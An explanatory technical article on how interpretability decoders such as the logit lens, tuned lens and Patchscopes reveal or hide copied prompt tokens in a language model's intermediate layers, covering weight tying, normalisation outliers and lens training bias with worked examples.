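# How the choice of decoder reveals or hides copied prompt tokens in a language model's intermediate layers

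## What is a prompt echo, and why does it depend on the decoder?

A prompt echo is a word, or a piece of one, that appears in a language model's prompt and again when a researcher decodes a vector from inside the model. Researchers decode these vectors because they may hold intermediate answers or facts that never reach the model's output. An echo is hard to interpret because the model may have copied the word in order to work with it, or the vector may simply still contain information from the input. Decoding the same vector with a different method may return no prompt words.

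### The parts of a transformer that matter for echoes

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for reading model internals.) An embedding table turns each token into a long vector, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so the hidden states at a position are snapshots of a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out, leaving normalisation aside:

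$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

The term $h_0$ is the embedding of the token at that position. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what its feed-forward network adds, working on each position separately. The first term matters most for echoes because the current token's embedding is a summand of every hidden state at its position. It becomes hard to detect only if later layers add something that cancels or outweighs it.

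Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. Some heads, called induction heads, continue patterns from earlier in the text. If B followed A before, they raise B's score when A appears again. After the final layer, layer normalisation brings the hidden state to a standard scale, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The model computes such a prediction at every position, but a chat window displays only the ones that extend the text.

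### Three kinds of echo in one prompt

Assuming each word is one token, a model with working induction heads should continue the prompt "Mr Green called. Please ring Mr" with "Green". Suppose a researcher decodes the hidden state at the final "Mr" from a middle layer.

If the decoder returns "Mr", the token at the position being read, that is a current-token echo. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, reading a Wikipedia passage. At the word "musical", the decoder returns "musical" up to layer 20 and then "instrument", although the next word in the text is "chord". Two tokens later, at "into", it returns "into" only up to layer 6 and then unrelated strings. An echo can therefore last much longer at one position than at another in the same sentence.

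If the decoder returns "Green" or "called", that is a context echo, because the token appears elsewhere in the prompt. But "Green" is also the correct prediction, so a token can be both an echo and a forecast. Counting every match with the prompt as a decoder failure would therefore misclassify successful readings of an induction head.

A target-prompt echo can arise only with decoders that insert the hidden state into a second text, called the target prompt. Suppose the target prompt reads "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and the researcher puts a hidden state from "Mr Green called" in place of the question mark. If the output is "hello", the word came from the target prompt, not from the hidden state.

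### Genuine echoes and artifacts

These labels record only where a matching token appears, so they don't distinguish a genuine echo from an echo artifact. A genuine echo reflects token information that the model holds and uses in its later computation, while an echo artifact is produced by the decoding method and has no corresponding role in that computation.

The echo "Mr" could be either one. An induction head at the final position uses the current token, "Mr", to find what followed "Mr" last time, so the token is still needed up to the layer where that head sits. After that layer, its embedding may remain in the sum even though no later component reads it. A decoder might return "Mr" both before and after that layer. Barez and colleagues warn of such "leftover" information in hidden states, which a classifier can detect although the model never uses it again. An echo of leftover information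 correctly shows what the vector contains but wrongly suggests that the model still uses it, so by the definition above it is an artifact.

A decoder can therefore show copying that plays no role in the model, or miss copying that does. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found input tokens when they decoded two model families, BLOOM and OPT, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), and these tokens may be examples of the first error. As an example of the second, a head may have already brought "Green" to the final position, but in a direction that the unembedding does not score highly. The researcher would then see noise and date the copying several layers too late. Lincroft and colleagues note more generally that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

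The number of top candidates a researcher inspects also affects where copying seems to occur. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, in which C enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 but ranks first only at the last layer. A researcher who looked only at the top token would therefore place the copying at the last layer instead of layer 6. Choosing the decoder that shows the fewest prompt words does not solve the problem, because a decoder that suppressed all of them would never show a false echo but would be useless for studying induction.

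### The decoders

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the simplest decoder. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a translator for each layer before the unembedding. Each translator is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) trained to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output.

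Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It also uses one matrix per layer, but this matrix is the average, over a thousand prompts, of how a small change in the hidden state shifts the final-layer states at the same position and all later ones. The lens returns the words that a hidden state tends to make the model output, at the current position or later.

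*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) decodes a hidden state by inserting it into a separate prompt and letting the model continue from there. LatentQA goes further by fine-tuning a language model to answer questions about an inserted vector in full sentences.

All of these decoders usually take the whole residual stream. An attention-output lens takes only what attention heads write, or passes a state through their weights. The simplest related method is direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as projecting a single layer's own addition into the vocabulary. Decoding only what a component adds is appealing for studying echoes because it leaves out the current token's embedding, which is a separate term in the residual stream's sum. However, a head can still read that embedding and write it back.

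### One notation for most of them

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also supply a notation that makes these methods comparable. The hidden state to be read comes from a source prompt $S$, position $i$, model $M$ and layer $\ell$. A decoder is then a choice of five settings $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$: a target prompt, a position in it, a mapping, a target model and a target layer. The decoder runs $M^*$ on $T$, overwrites one hidden state,

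$$\bar{h}^{\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\ell}_{i}),$$

and lets the computation continue from layer $\ell^*$ upward. The Jacobian lens is younger than the notation but fits it, since applying that lens amounts to replacing all later layers with one matrix, $J_\ell$.

| Decoder | Mapping $f$ | Target layer $\ell^*$ | Target prompt $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none (identity) | last | makes no difference |
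| Tuned lens | trained affine map, $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ | last | makes no difference |
| Jacobian lens | averaged Jacobian, $J_\ell h$ | last | makes no difference |
| Patchscope, token identity | none (identity) | same as source layer | examples of tokens repeated |
| Patchscope, entity description | none (identity) | same as source layer | "subject: description" examples, then a placeholder |

The target model can be the source model itself in all five rows, so the differences are in the mapping, the target layer and the target prompt.

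The mapping determines which directions of the vector reach the unembedding, and how strongly. Belrose and colleagues write the model's true output as the normalised sum of the hidden state and all later updates, multiplied by the unembedding. The logit lens sets those updates to zero. If a later layer would have erased "Mr" from the sum, the logit lens leaves out that erasure and the echo survives. A trained map can make up for such erasure on average, but it may also shrink a copied token that the model was still going to use. What the map learns depends on its training target, which the table does not show. Belrose and colleagues minimise the divergence between two output distributions, whereas the version of the tuned lens that Ghandeharioun and colleagues built for comparison minimises the squared distance between hidden states. Both are affine maps to the last layer, but they may treat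 an echo differently.

The target layer determines whether a target-prompt echo is possible. When $\ell^*$ is the last layer, only normalisation and unembedding follow the insertion. No attention head runs after it, so no word of $T$ can get in, which is why the target prompt makes no difference in the first three rows. When $\ell^*$ is lower, the remaining layers can carry out the erasure that the logit lens omits, but they can also read the target prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw this when they inserted states for "Paris Hilton" from layer 7 onward into Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and got descriptions of the placeholder letter "x".

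If the target prompt is the same as the source prompt and the state is put back exactly where it came from, the model gives its ordinary output, and its attention heads can read the whole source text. With a different target prompt, the attention heads no longer have access to that text, so any context echo that still appears cannot come from attending to the source again.

An output word that matches the source prompt need not have been stored in the vector, because the layers above the insertion can add knowledge from their weights. Suppose the source prompt mentions both France and Paris, and the researcher inserts the hidden state from "France" at the x in "The capital of x is". The model will probably output "Paris", which appears in the source prompt, but it may have recalled the word from its weights.

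The target model and target position matter less in the usual configurations. A larger target model has more knowledge to add, and the position matters mainly when the decoder generates several tokens, because each new token can attend to the tokens before it.

### Present in the vector, used by the model, about to be said

Whether an echo is genuine depends on whether the model uses the copied token, which decoding does not measure directly. Each of the claims "the vector contains Green", "the model uses Green" and "the model is about to say Green" can be true while another is false.

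An intermediate layer can contain a token that the model never outputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens and related methods recover facts the model was instructed not to reveal. A decodable token can also be leftover information that the model doesn't use. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, treats a high logit-lens score as evidence about representation only and pairs it with interventions on the hidden states. The top decoded token may also differ from the one that the hidden state causes the model to output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at "Tower", from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. Moving that state into a prompt that asks for the city of the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

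That last step is activation patching, one of the two usual tests of use. In the running example, the researcher would copy the hidden state at the final "Mr" into a run on "Mr Brown called. Please ring Mr". If the state comes from a layer before the induction head acts, the model should still answer "Brown", because the head will attend to "Brown" in the new prompt and copy it. The answer should switch to "Green" if the state comes from after the head has acted. This locates the layer where the copying happens without using a decoder, and the researcher can then check at which layers each decoder shows "Green".

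The other test removes information. Given a direction $w$ along which a classifier detects the token, amnesic probing subtracts that component,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w,$$

and measures how far the model's behaviour changes. A large drop is evidence of use, though the subtraction may have damaged something else along with the token. The absence of a drop proves less than one might hope, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information redundantly or reach the answer by another route.

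The decoders are also designed to measure different things, which explains some of their disagreement over echoes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens to the tuned lens because the study is about how close a state already is to a readable answer, not what the state would become after further processing. The tuned lens is trained on the model's final output, so its readings tend toward the model's upcoming prediction. The token-identity Patchscope uses a prompt of repeated tokens, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues mainly tested it by how often its top token matched the model's own next-token prediction. By that measure, "Mr" is wrong at every layer, including the layers where an induction head is using it to find "Green".

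## Why does the logit lens return the input token in some models and not in others?

The logit lens has no trained parameters of its own and uses no second prompt, so when it returns the token at the position being read, the cause must be in the hidden state, the final normalisation or the unembedding matrix.

### What the formula leaves out

Write $F_k$ for everything layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, attention and feed-forward network together. In a model with $L$ layers, the final logits are

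$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big]\, W_U .$$

Belrose and colleagues obtain the logit lens by setting the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U .$$

The logit lens sets the later layers' contribution to zero, which Belrose and colleagues point out is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If those layers add a vector that is far from zero on average, leaving it out gives the unembedding an input unlike those it received in training.

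The hidden state itself is the current token's embedding plus the updates so far. Call the current token $x$, its embedding $e_x$, and the column of $W_U$ that scores a token $v$ its output vector, $u_v$. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens ranks $x$ first when, for every other token $v$,

$$e_x \cdot (u_x - u_v) \;>\; \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} F_k \cdot (u_v - u_x).$$

The left side is the head start that the embedding gives its own token. The right side measures how strongly the updates so far favour $v$ over $x$. A current-token echo ends at the layer where the right side first exceeds the left for some $v$. An echo can also occur without a head start if the updates favour $x$ because some component has written the current token back into the stream.

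A small example shows the input token's head start. Suppose a model has no normalisation and uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so that $u_v = e_v$. Its vocabulary has three tokens, "France", "Paris" and "Rome", whose vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. At the word "France", the model scales the embedding up to 3 units and the early layers add 2 units of "Paris". The logits are 3, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The lens returns "France", even though the early layers have added only "Paris".

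If a later layer subtracts the 3 units of "France", the final logits are 0, 2 and 0, and "Paris" gets a probability of 0.79. Now suppose the model has a separate unembedding matrix whose vectors are all orthogonal to the embedding of "France", and the early layers write their 2 units along the output vector of "Paris". The lens then already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.79 at the intermediate layer, even though the state still contains the 3 units of "France".

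### GPT-2 in 2020, BLOOM and OPT in 2023

The early observations conflict. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist decoded GPT-2's intermediate layers as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, mostly using the version with about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The early layers almost never gave the input token. They gave either nonsense or simple guesses about the next word, such as "enormous" after "GPT-3, an". By the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, the decoded distribution after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from the input to the output across the layers.

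After a commenter pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, nostalgebraist added an addendum that also compared each layer with the input. The jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A token at rank 500 is still in the top one per cent, so the input token was no longer GPT-2's top prediction but was still far from the bottom. How far it fell depended on context, since three commas in the same passage followed quite different paths. The rare word "plasma", which the model would need to copy later in its text, kept a very high rank.

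Three years later, Belrose and colleagues found the opposite behaviour in BLOOM and in OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. The top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, and in BLOOM 560M the input token had very high probability at many layers and positions. They show a grid of decoded tokens for each model, which is good evidence that the input token is returned but does not give the average rate over a large body of text.

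The two studies used slightly different versions of the lens. nostalgebraist normalised the states but left out LayerNorm's learned rescaling of each dimension, while Belrose and colleagues' formula includes LayerNorm without leaving out the rescaling. The rescaling can change which token ranks first, but it probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Belrose and colleagues also report that the simple lens works reasonably well on GPT-2.

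### Shared embeddings are not a sufficient cause

Weight tying, the use of one matrix for input and output as in the toy example, does not by itself explain why the logit lens returns the input token. Tying does favor that token, because the embedding's score for its own token is its squared length, $e_x \cdot e_x$, which is usually larger than its product with any other token's vector. Yet GPT-2 also shares its matrix, and the lens does not return the input token there. After reading a popular reimplementation, a commenter on nostalgebraist's post doubted that GPT-2 ties its weights, but nostalgebraist pointed to OpenAI's own code, which uses the same variable for input and output.

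A tied model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Without any layers, it would score "York" after "New" as $e_{\text{New}} \cdot e_{\text{York}}$, which is also the score of "New" after "York". *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, cites the general result that a tied model without layers cannot perfectly model bigrams, meaning predictions of the next token from the current one alone. Since text seldom repeats a word immediately, a tied model must overcome the input token's initial advantage somewhere before its last layer. On this view, GPT-2 and BLOOM differ in how early they do so.

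The head start also varies between tokens. *Copy Suppression* notes that function words such as "of" and "the" tend to have shorter output vectors in GPT-2 Small, so their score for themselves is smaller. That would fit the example from Lys and colleagues in which the echo of "musical" outlasted that of "into", although two words from one passage are weak evidence.

### What the first layer does

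The best evidence that GPT-2's hidden states shift early from the input token toward the output comes from Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*. For each layer, they used 128,000 tokens of web text to fit one linear map from the hidden states back to the input embeddings and another forward to the final-layer states. They computed the median angle by which each map rotates the hidden states. If a layer's states were still the input embeddings, the map back would be the identity and the angle would be zero. In GPT-2 large, the first layer raises the angle to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and lowers the angle to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. By this measure, the states are closer to the output than to the input after the first of 36 layers.

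Chang and Bergen also looked for the weights responsible by freezing each model and searching for a small subset that could still make bigram predictions with all other weights set to zero. The largest share of these weights is in the first layer's feed-forward network. In GPT-2 large, a subset of 0.10% of the non-embedding weights reproduces much of the first-layer rotation, but a random subset of the same size does not. Removing the bigram subset from the full model badly damages its predictions, while removing a random subset has almost no effect.

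nostalgebraist had considered this mechanism in 2020: the model might keep "plasma" in the form of the kind of word that follows "plasma". The objection at the time was that the early readings should then look like naive guesses at the next word, and just as often they were oddities like "Garland". Chang and Bergen's result makes the mechanism more plausible, but it doesn't remove that objection, since their fitted maps can find a next-token pattern that the bare unembedding turns into nonsense.

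*Copy Suppression* directly tested whether later layers of GPT-2 Small need the token's original embedding. It subtracted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first feed-forward network had added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents should have risen if later layers needed the embedding, but it fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. By that point, the first feed-forward network has written the token's identity in a form that later components can use.

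The first layer matters in untied models as well. Belrose and colleagues replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn with one that adds nothing, and only the loss of the first layer did serious harm. Chang and Bergen found the first-layer rotation in Pythia too. Neither result explains why the logit lens still returns the input token in BLOOM and OPT 125M. Their first layers may write a smaller update, or one that leaves the embedding's own direction unchanged. A researcher could check this by comparing the two sides of the inequality above, layer by layer. Rotation angles aren't enough, because Chang and Bergen deliberately ignore changes of scale. Scaling a direction down preserves the information along it but can change which token the logit lens ranks first.

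### Current open models

Most large open models no longer share one matrix between the input embedding and the output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 use separate matrices. Qwen3 models share one matrix up to 4 billion parameters and use separate ones from 8 billion upward. A researcher who moves from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B may therefore see the logit lens return the input token less often, even if both models process the prompt in the same way.

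When the input and output embedding matrices are separate, the input token starts with almost no advantage. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's input and output vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The average was 0.012 in an untied version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. *Representational Capacity* (2026) likewise finds the two vectors largely orthogonal in several untied models. As a result, decoding the raw embedding of "France" gives "France" a score hardly higher than that of any other token.

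Untied models can still echo the input token. When Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear map from the input vectors of the untied OLMo-1B to its output vectors, the average similarity rose to 0.574. One matrix can therefore capture a good part of the relation between the two vocabularies, and an early layer could learn something similar and write the current token in its output direction. Some component must have produced such an echo, so it would be more informative than an echo in a tied model, which may just be the embedding passing through.

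Lopardo and colleagues found that early states are harder to decode in tied models, which use the same vectors for input and output, although this sharing might be expected to make them easier to read. Even after they had trained a correction for each layer, the decoded distribution at the input differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 in the untied one. For Qwen3, the difference was about 25 bits in the tied 4B model and 12 in the untied 8B model, though model size may explain part of that gap. They attribute the effect to training, because about 70% of the learning signal to the shared matrix came from its output role in the first thousand steps of the tied OLMo-1B. The matrix then resembles an ordinary output matrix, and its embeddings are less suitable as input to the first layer.

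These studies measure the conditions for an echo but not how often one occurs. *Darkness Visible* (2026) does not measure that frequency either. It decodes a 12-layer model at 204,800 positions and counts how often the top token is the correct next one. The logit lens scores 0.7% on the raw embedding, 3.0% after the first layer, 10.8% after the seventh and 39.0% after the last. These scores show how little of the final prediction the early readings contain, but a reading that misses the next token may be an echo, a frequent word or nonsense, and the count does not distinguish them. The 2020 and 2023 observations therefore remain the direct evidence on GPT-2, BLOOM and OPT, and it would be unwise to apply them to Llama 3 or a large Qwen3 model, whose matrices differ in the respect that matters most.

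### Normalisation and outlier dimensions

Normalisation affects an echo in two ways. First, it divides the state by a single number, which makes the probabilities flatter or sharper but doesn't change the order of the tokens unless the normalisation also adds a bias term. Second, it multiplies each dimension by a learned factor, which can change the order. The model may have learned these factors for final-layer states, where the current token's embedding hardly matters, but the logit lens also applies them to early states, where the embedding still matters.

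Both effects become severe when a few dimensions take enormous values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows for LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2 that such values almost entirely determine the number by which normalisation divides. The other dimensions shrink towards zero, and the normalised states of two different tokens become extremely similar. This happens in the normalisation before an attention layer, but the final normalisation uses the same arithmetic.

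An outlier can hide an echo as well as a prediction. Suppose the state in the toy example has a fourth dimension with the value 100 and is divided by its root mean square, as in many current models. The divisor is about 50, so the logits of "France" and "Paris" drop from 3 and 2 to 0.06 and 0.04. The lens still ranks "France" first, but with a probability of only 0.34. If the output vector of "Rome" has a component of just 0.1 along the new dimension, its logit becomes 0.20 and the lens returns "Rome". The same would happen at any position with that outlier, whatever the token there.

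The size of the largest activations differs greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that they reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in Llama-3-8B activations grow gradually and peak at only 30 to 40, in the final layers. GPT-2 models also have large activations, which may be part of why their early readings include so much nonsense, though no experiment here isolates the cause.

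The later layers often remove the outliers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces them to the first layer's feed-forward network. The residual stream carries them through the model until the last layers add values of similar size and opposite sign in the same dimensions. The logit lens sets those last updates to zero, so it keeps the outlier. This could also explain the results of a variant that nostalgebraist tried on the GPT-Neo models, where the plain lens had failed. The variant passes the intermediate state through the model's last layer before decoding. Belrose and colleagues found it only partly successful, with no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B. If two or more layers together cancel the outlier, keeping only one of them would leave part of it in place.

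### Bias and echo are separate faults

Belrose and colleagues also measured how far the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of context. They averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary token over all positions in a dataset, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens's probabilities for the tokens the model typically predicts are too low by a factor of 16 to 32, taking a geometric average. The same measure between the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, is only 0.0068 bits. A learned translator removes most of the lens's bias.

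The divergence of 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo is evidence that the lens gives certain tokens too much probability whatever the input, as outliers or a missing average update would cause. It does not measure echoing, because a lens that only echoed would have a divergence near zero. If a lens gave the current token a probability of 1 at every position, its average prediction over a dataset would equal the frequency of each token in the text. A well-trained model's average prediction is close to the same frequencies, since nearly every token in a text is also the next token of the position before it. A test for echoing needs to compare the decoded token with the actual token at each position.

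### Is the echo false?

The echoed input token is usually wrong as a prediction of the next token. BLOOM gives most words a low probability of occurring twice in a row, and Belrose and colleagues count the echo among the lens's pathologies because it hides any plausible continuation. But the echo can still correctly identify what the vector contains. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate linear classifier at each layer to identify the input token from its hidden state. The classifiers are very accurate in the earliest layers, worst around the middle of the network and better again later on, before a final decline near the output. An early echo therefore agrees with a method that doesn't depend on the unembedding. GPT-2's lack of echoes doesn't show that its hidden states have lost the input token, because a token can be easy to recover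 from a state even when the logit lens ranks it five-hundredth.

*What do your logits know?* stresses that a classifier can recover a token's identity without showing whether the model uses it. The subtraction experiment on GPT-2 Small comes closer to settling that question. In that model, the original embedding is leftover information once the first feed-forward network has run, though later layers still use the token's identity in its rewritten form. An echo of the input token that came from the original embedding would therefore be an artifact.

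Repeating the same subtraction after each layer of BLOOM or OPT 125M would show whether their long-lasting echoes are of this kind. If the echo disappeared but the loss didn't change, the lens had been displaying an embedding that the model no longer needed. If the loss rose, later layers were still using the embedding, and the echo would be genuine up to that depth.

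## Does training a lens toward the final output hide copying that really happens?

Training a lens toward the final output can hide real copying, because the tuned lens learns what the skipped layers usually do to a hidden state. If those layers usually erase the current token, the lens learns to erase it too, even at depths where the model still uses it. How much copying the lens hides depends mainly on its training text and on whether the model later outputs the copied word.

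### What the loss rewards

At each layer, Belrose and colleagues put a translator, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, in front of the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector stands in for the average update that the logit lens leaves out. The matrix corrects for the way the layout of hidden states changes between layer $\ell$ and the last layer. Belrose and colleagues choose both to minimise

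$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big],$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution at a position, $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at the same position, and the average runs over the positions of a training text. The model itself stays frozen. Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens, and 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each then adjust it.

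Nothing in this loss rewards the lens for showing what the hidden state contains. To see what it does reward, suppose a lens can read only one feature $z$ of the state but can assign any distribution $q_z$ to each value of $z$. Let $\bar p_z$ be the average of the model's final distributions over all training positions with that value. The loss at those positions is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_z)\mid z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p_z)\mid z\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_z\,\|\,q_z).$$

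The first term on the right measures how much the model's predictions vary among positions that share $z$, and it does not depend on $q_z$. The second term is zero only when $q_z = \bar p_z$. A sufficiently flexible lens that reads one feature therefore returns the average final prediction given that feature.

### The same state can yield 2% or 90%

Suppose a hidden state perfectly encodes "the token here is X", and a flexible lens reads only that feature. The lens gives X the model's average probability of X coming next at such positions in the lens's training text. That average might be 2% in one text and 90% in a repetitive one, like a song refrain, even though the model and the hidden state are the same in both cases.

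The 2% lens hides a token that the state contains. The 90% lens can make the opposite error. It may return X at a layer where no attention head has copied anything yet, because copying usually followed such states in training. A researcher would then date the copying too early. Barez and colleagues report, citing Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian-lens paper, that the tuned lens skips more of the intermediate computation than the logit lens does.

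One way to detect the problem is to train two sets of translators, one on ordinary prose and one on repetitive text. If an echo is much stronger with one set than with the other, the training text is partly responsible. A narrow training set doesn't always matter, however. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) trained tuned lenses only on prompts from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, and got similar results with them and with the logit lens on 100 held-out prompts. That exploratory comparison used a single training seed and tracked the scores of two answer labels, so it doesn't show what happened to other words in the prompt.

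Different patterns of prediction can also produce the same average. The model might give X a probability of 2% at every position, or 90% at one position in 45 and almost nothing at the others. A lens that reads only the identity of X returns 2% in both cases. But real hidden states contain more than one feature. If the state also encodes that the current line is a refrain, and the translator can detect this, the lens can give X a high probability on refrain lines and a low one elsewhere.

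A probability of 2% for X may still be informative. If X makes up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, 2% is 2,000 times its usual share and may put X among the top ten candidates. A researcher will miss this by looking only at the top token instead of comparing each token's probability with its usual share.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses ranks in this way to look for an unstated intermediate answer. To answer a question such as "In which city was the author of Dracula born?", the model may need to retrieve "Bram Stoker" first. The study trains tuned lenses with the KL loss and records how highly they rank the first token of the intermediate answer at the position of "Dracula" in every layer. But the next word after "Dracula" is "born", and the lens will rank "Bram" highly only to the extent that similar states tend to come just before "Bram" in its training text. A low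 rank is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't retrieved the name, though a high rank is good evidence that it has.

### Which echoes survive

In the earlier prompt "Mr Green called. Please ring Mr", the model is about to output "Green" once the induction head has written "Green" into the state at the final "Mr". Such states usually precede the copied word in the training text too, so the tuned lens should still show the copied word, and may show it more clearly than the logit lens.

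The tuned lens should drop the echo of "Mr" itself, since "Mr" almost never follows "Mr". It will do so even at the layers before the induction head, where the model still needs "Mr" to find the earlier match. The tuned lens therefore hides a genuine echo at those layers, as well as the leftover embedding that makes the logit lens return "Mr" at later layers.

A third possibility is that the model copies a token and a later component, such as a copy-suppressing attention head, cancels it. Suppose a head writes a copied name into the state at layer 10, and a later layer removes it in nine cases out of ten. If the model's final probability for the name is 90% in the remaining case and almost zero in the others, the average is about 9%. If a lens trained to match the final output can't distinguish these cases at layer 10, it will give the name about 9% every time, even though the head copied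 it every time.

But this holds only if the training text contains many such cancellations. If they are rare, the average comes mostly from cases where the copy survived, and the lens will give a copied name high probability even where the model is about to cancel it. A tuned lens is therefore more likely to hide copies that the model routinely cancels than ones it rarely cancels.

### What an affine map cannot separate

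The averaging result assumes a lens that can turn any feature into any distribution. A translator is less flexible because it applies the same matrix and vector to every state at its layer. It can remove the current token's identity only if doing so doesn't also remove predictions of the same token.

Suppose one direction in the hidden state encodes "the token here is France" and another encodes "France comes next". If neither direction is a multiple of the other, a matrix can set the first to zero and leave the second unchanged. After the matrix is applied, a state containing only the first direction gives "France" no advantage, while a state containing only the second still predicts it.

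Now suppose both messages use the same direction. The state at the word "France" has 3 units along it, a state just before "France" has 2, and all other states have 0. An affine map turns $s$ units into a score of $\alpha s + \beta$ for "France". If $\alpha$ is positive, this score is higher at the word "France" itself than at the position where "France" is the right prediction. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, the lens never predicts "France" from this direction. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help because it moves the score by the same amount in every state, so the translator can't remove the echo without losing the prediction.

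If another direction in the state marks the current token as a country, the matrix can weaken the echo by lowering the score of "France" whenever that mark is present. But this would also lower the score of "France" after "Italy and" if the mark carries over to "and".

Separating current-token information from predictions is harder with a full vocabulary. GPT-2 and Pythia have about 50,000 tokens and BLOOM has more than 250,000, but their hidden states have far fewer dimensions, so they can't have an independent direction for every current token, let alone a second one for every prediction. An affine map can remove all the current-token information without losing predictions only if that information occupies a limited part of the space and predictions occupy another.

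Tied models seem to be the hardest case, because the two signals overlap for as long as the original embedding remains in the residual stream. The translator should be able to separate them more easily in the untied models that Lopardo and colleagues measured.

In practice, the separation works at least in part. Belrose and colleagues report a much lower perplexity with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on BLOOM 560M, where the logit-lens readings contain many confident echoes. Perplexity is higher when a decoder predicts the next token poorly, so a lens that gave most of the probability to the input token would have a very high perplexity. The translators must therefore have removed most of the confident echoes, although Belrose and colleagues don't count how many are left.

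Training may also fail to find the best affine map. *LatentLens* (2026), which follows the same recipe, writes the translator as $h + Wh + b$ and starts $W$ at zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then pulls the translator back towards the identity. The tuned lens may therefore stay close to the logit lens along directions that seldom vary in the training text, and may still show copies of rare tokens there.

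### Frequent words and answer options

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied published tuned lenses to four models as these predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions.

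Gupta and colleagues interpret these early readings as statistical guesses by the model, which has gathered little context at that depth, and they report that ablations of the lens support this interpretation. But the lens's training loss alone would produce much the same pattern, whether or not the model was guessing. Where a translator can extract little about the context, its best answer is close to the model's average prediction over all text, in which frequent words such as "the" dominate.

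Decoding "the" can hide an echo by displacing the current token from the top rank at the layers where a trained classifier identifies that token most accurately. It can also create false matches, because "the" occurs in most English prompts. A simple count of decoded tokens that match the prompt would therefore include many context echoes that come only from the average.

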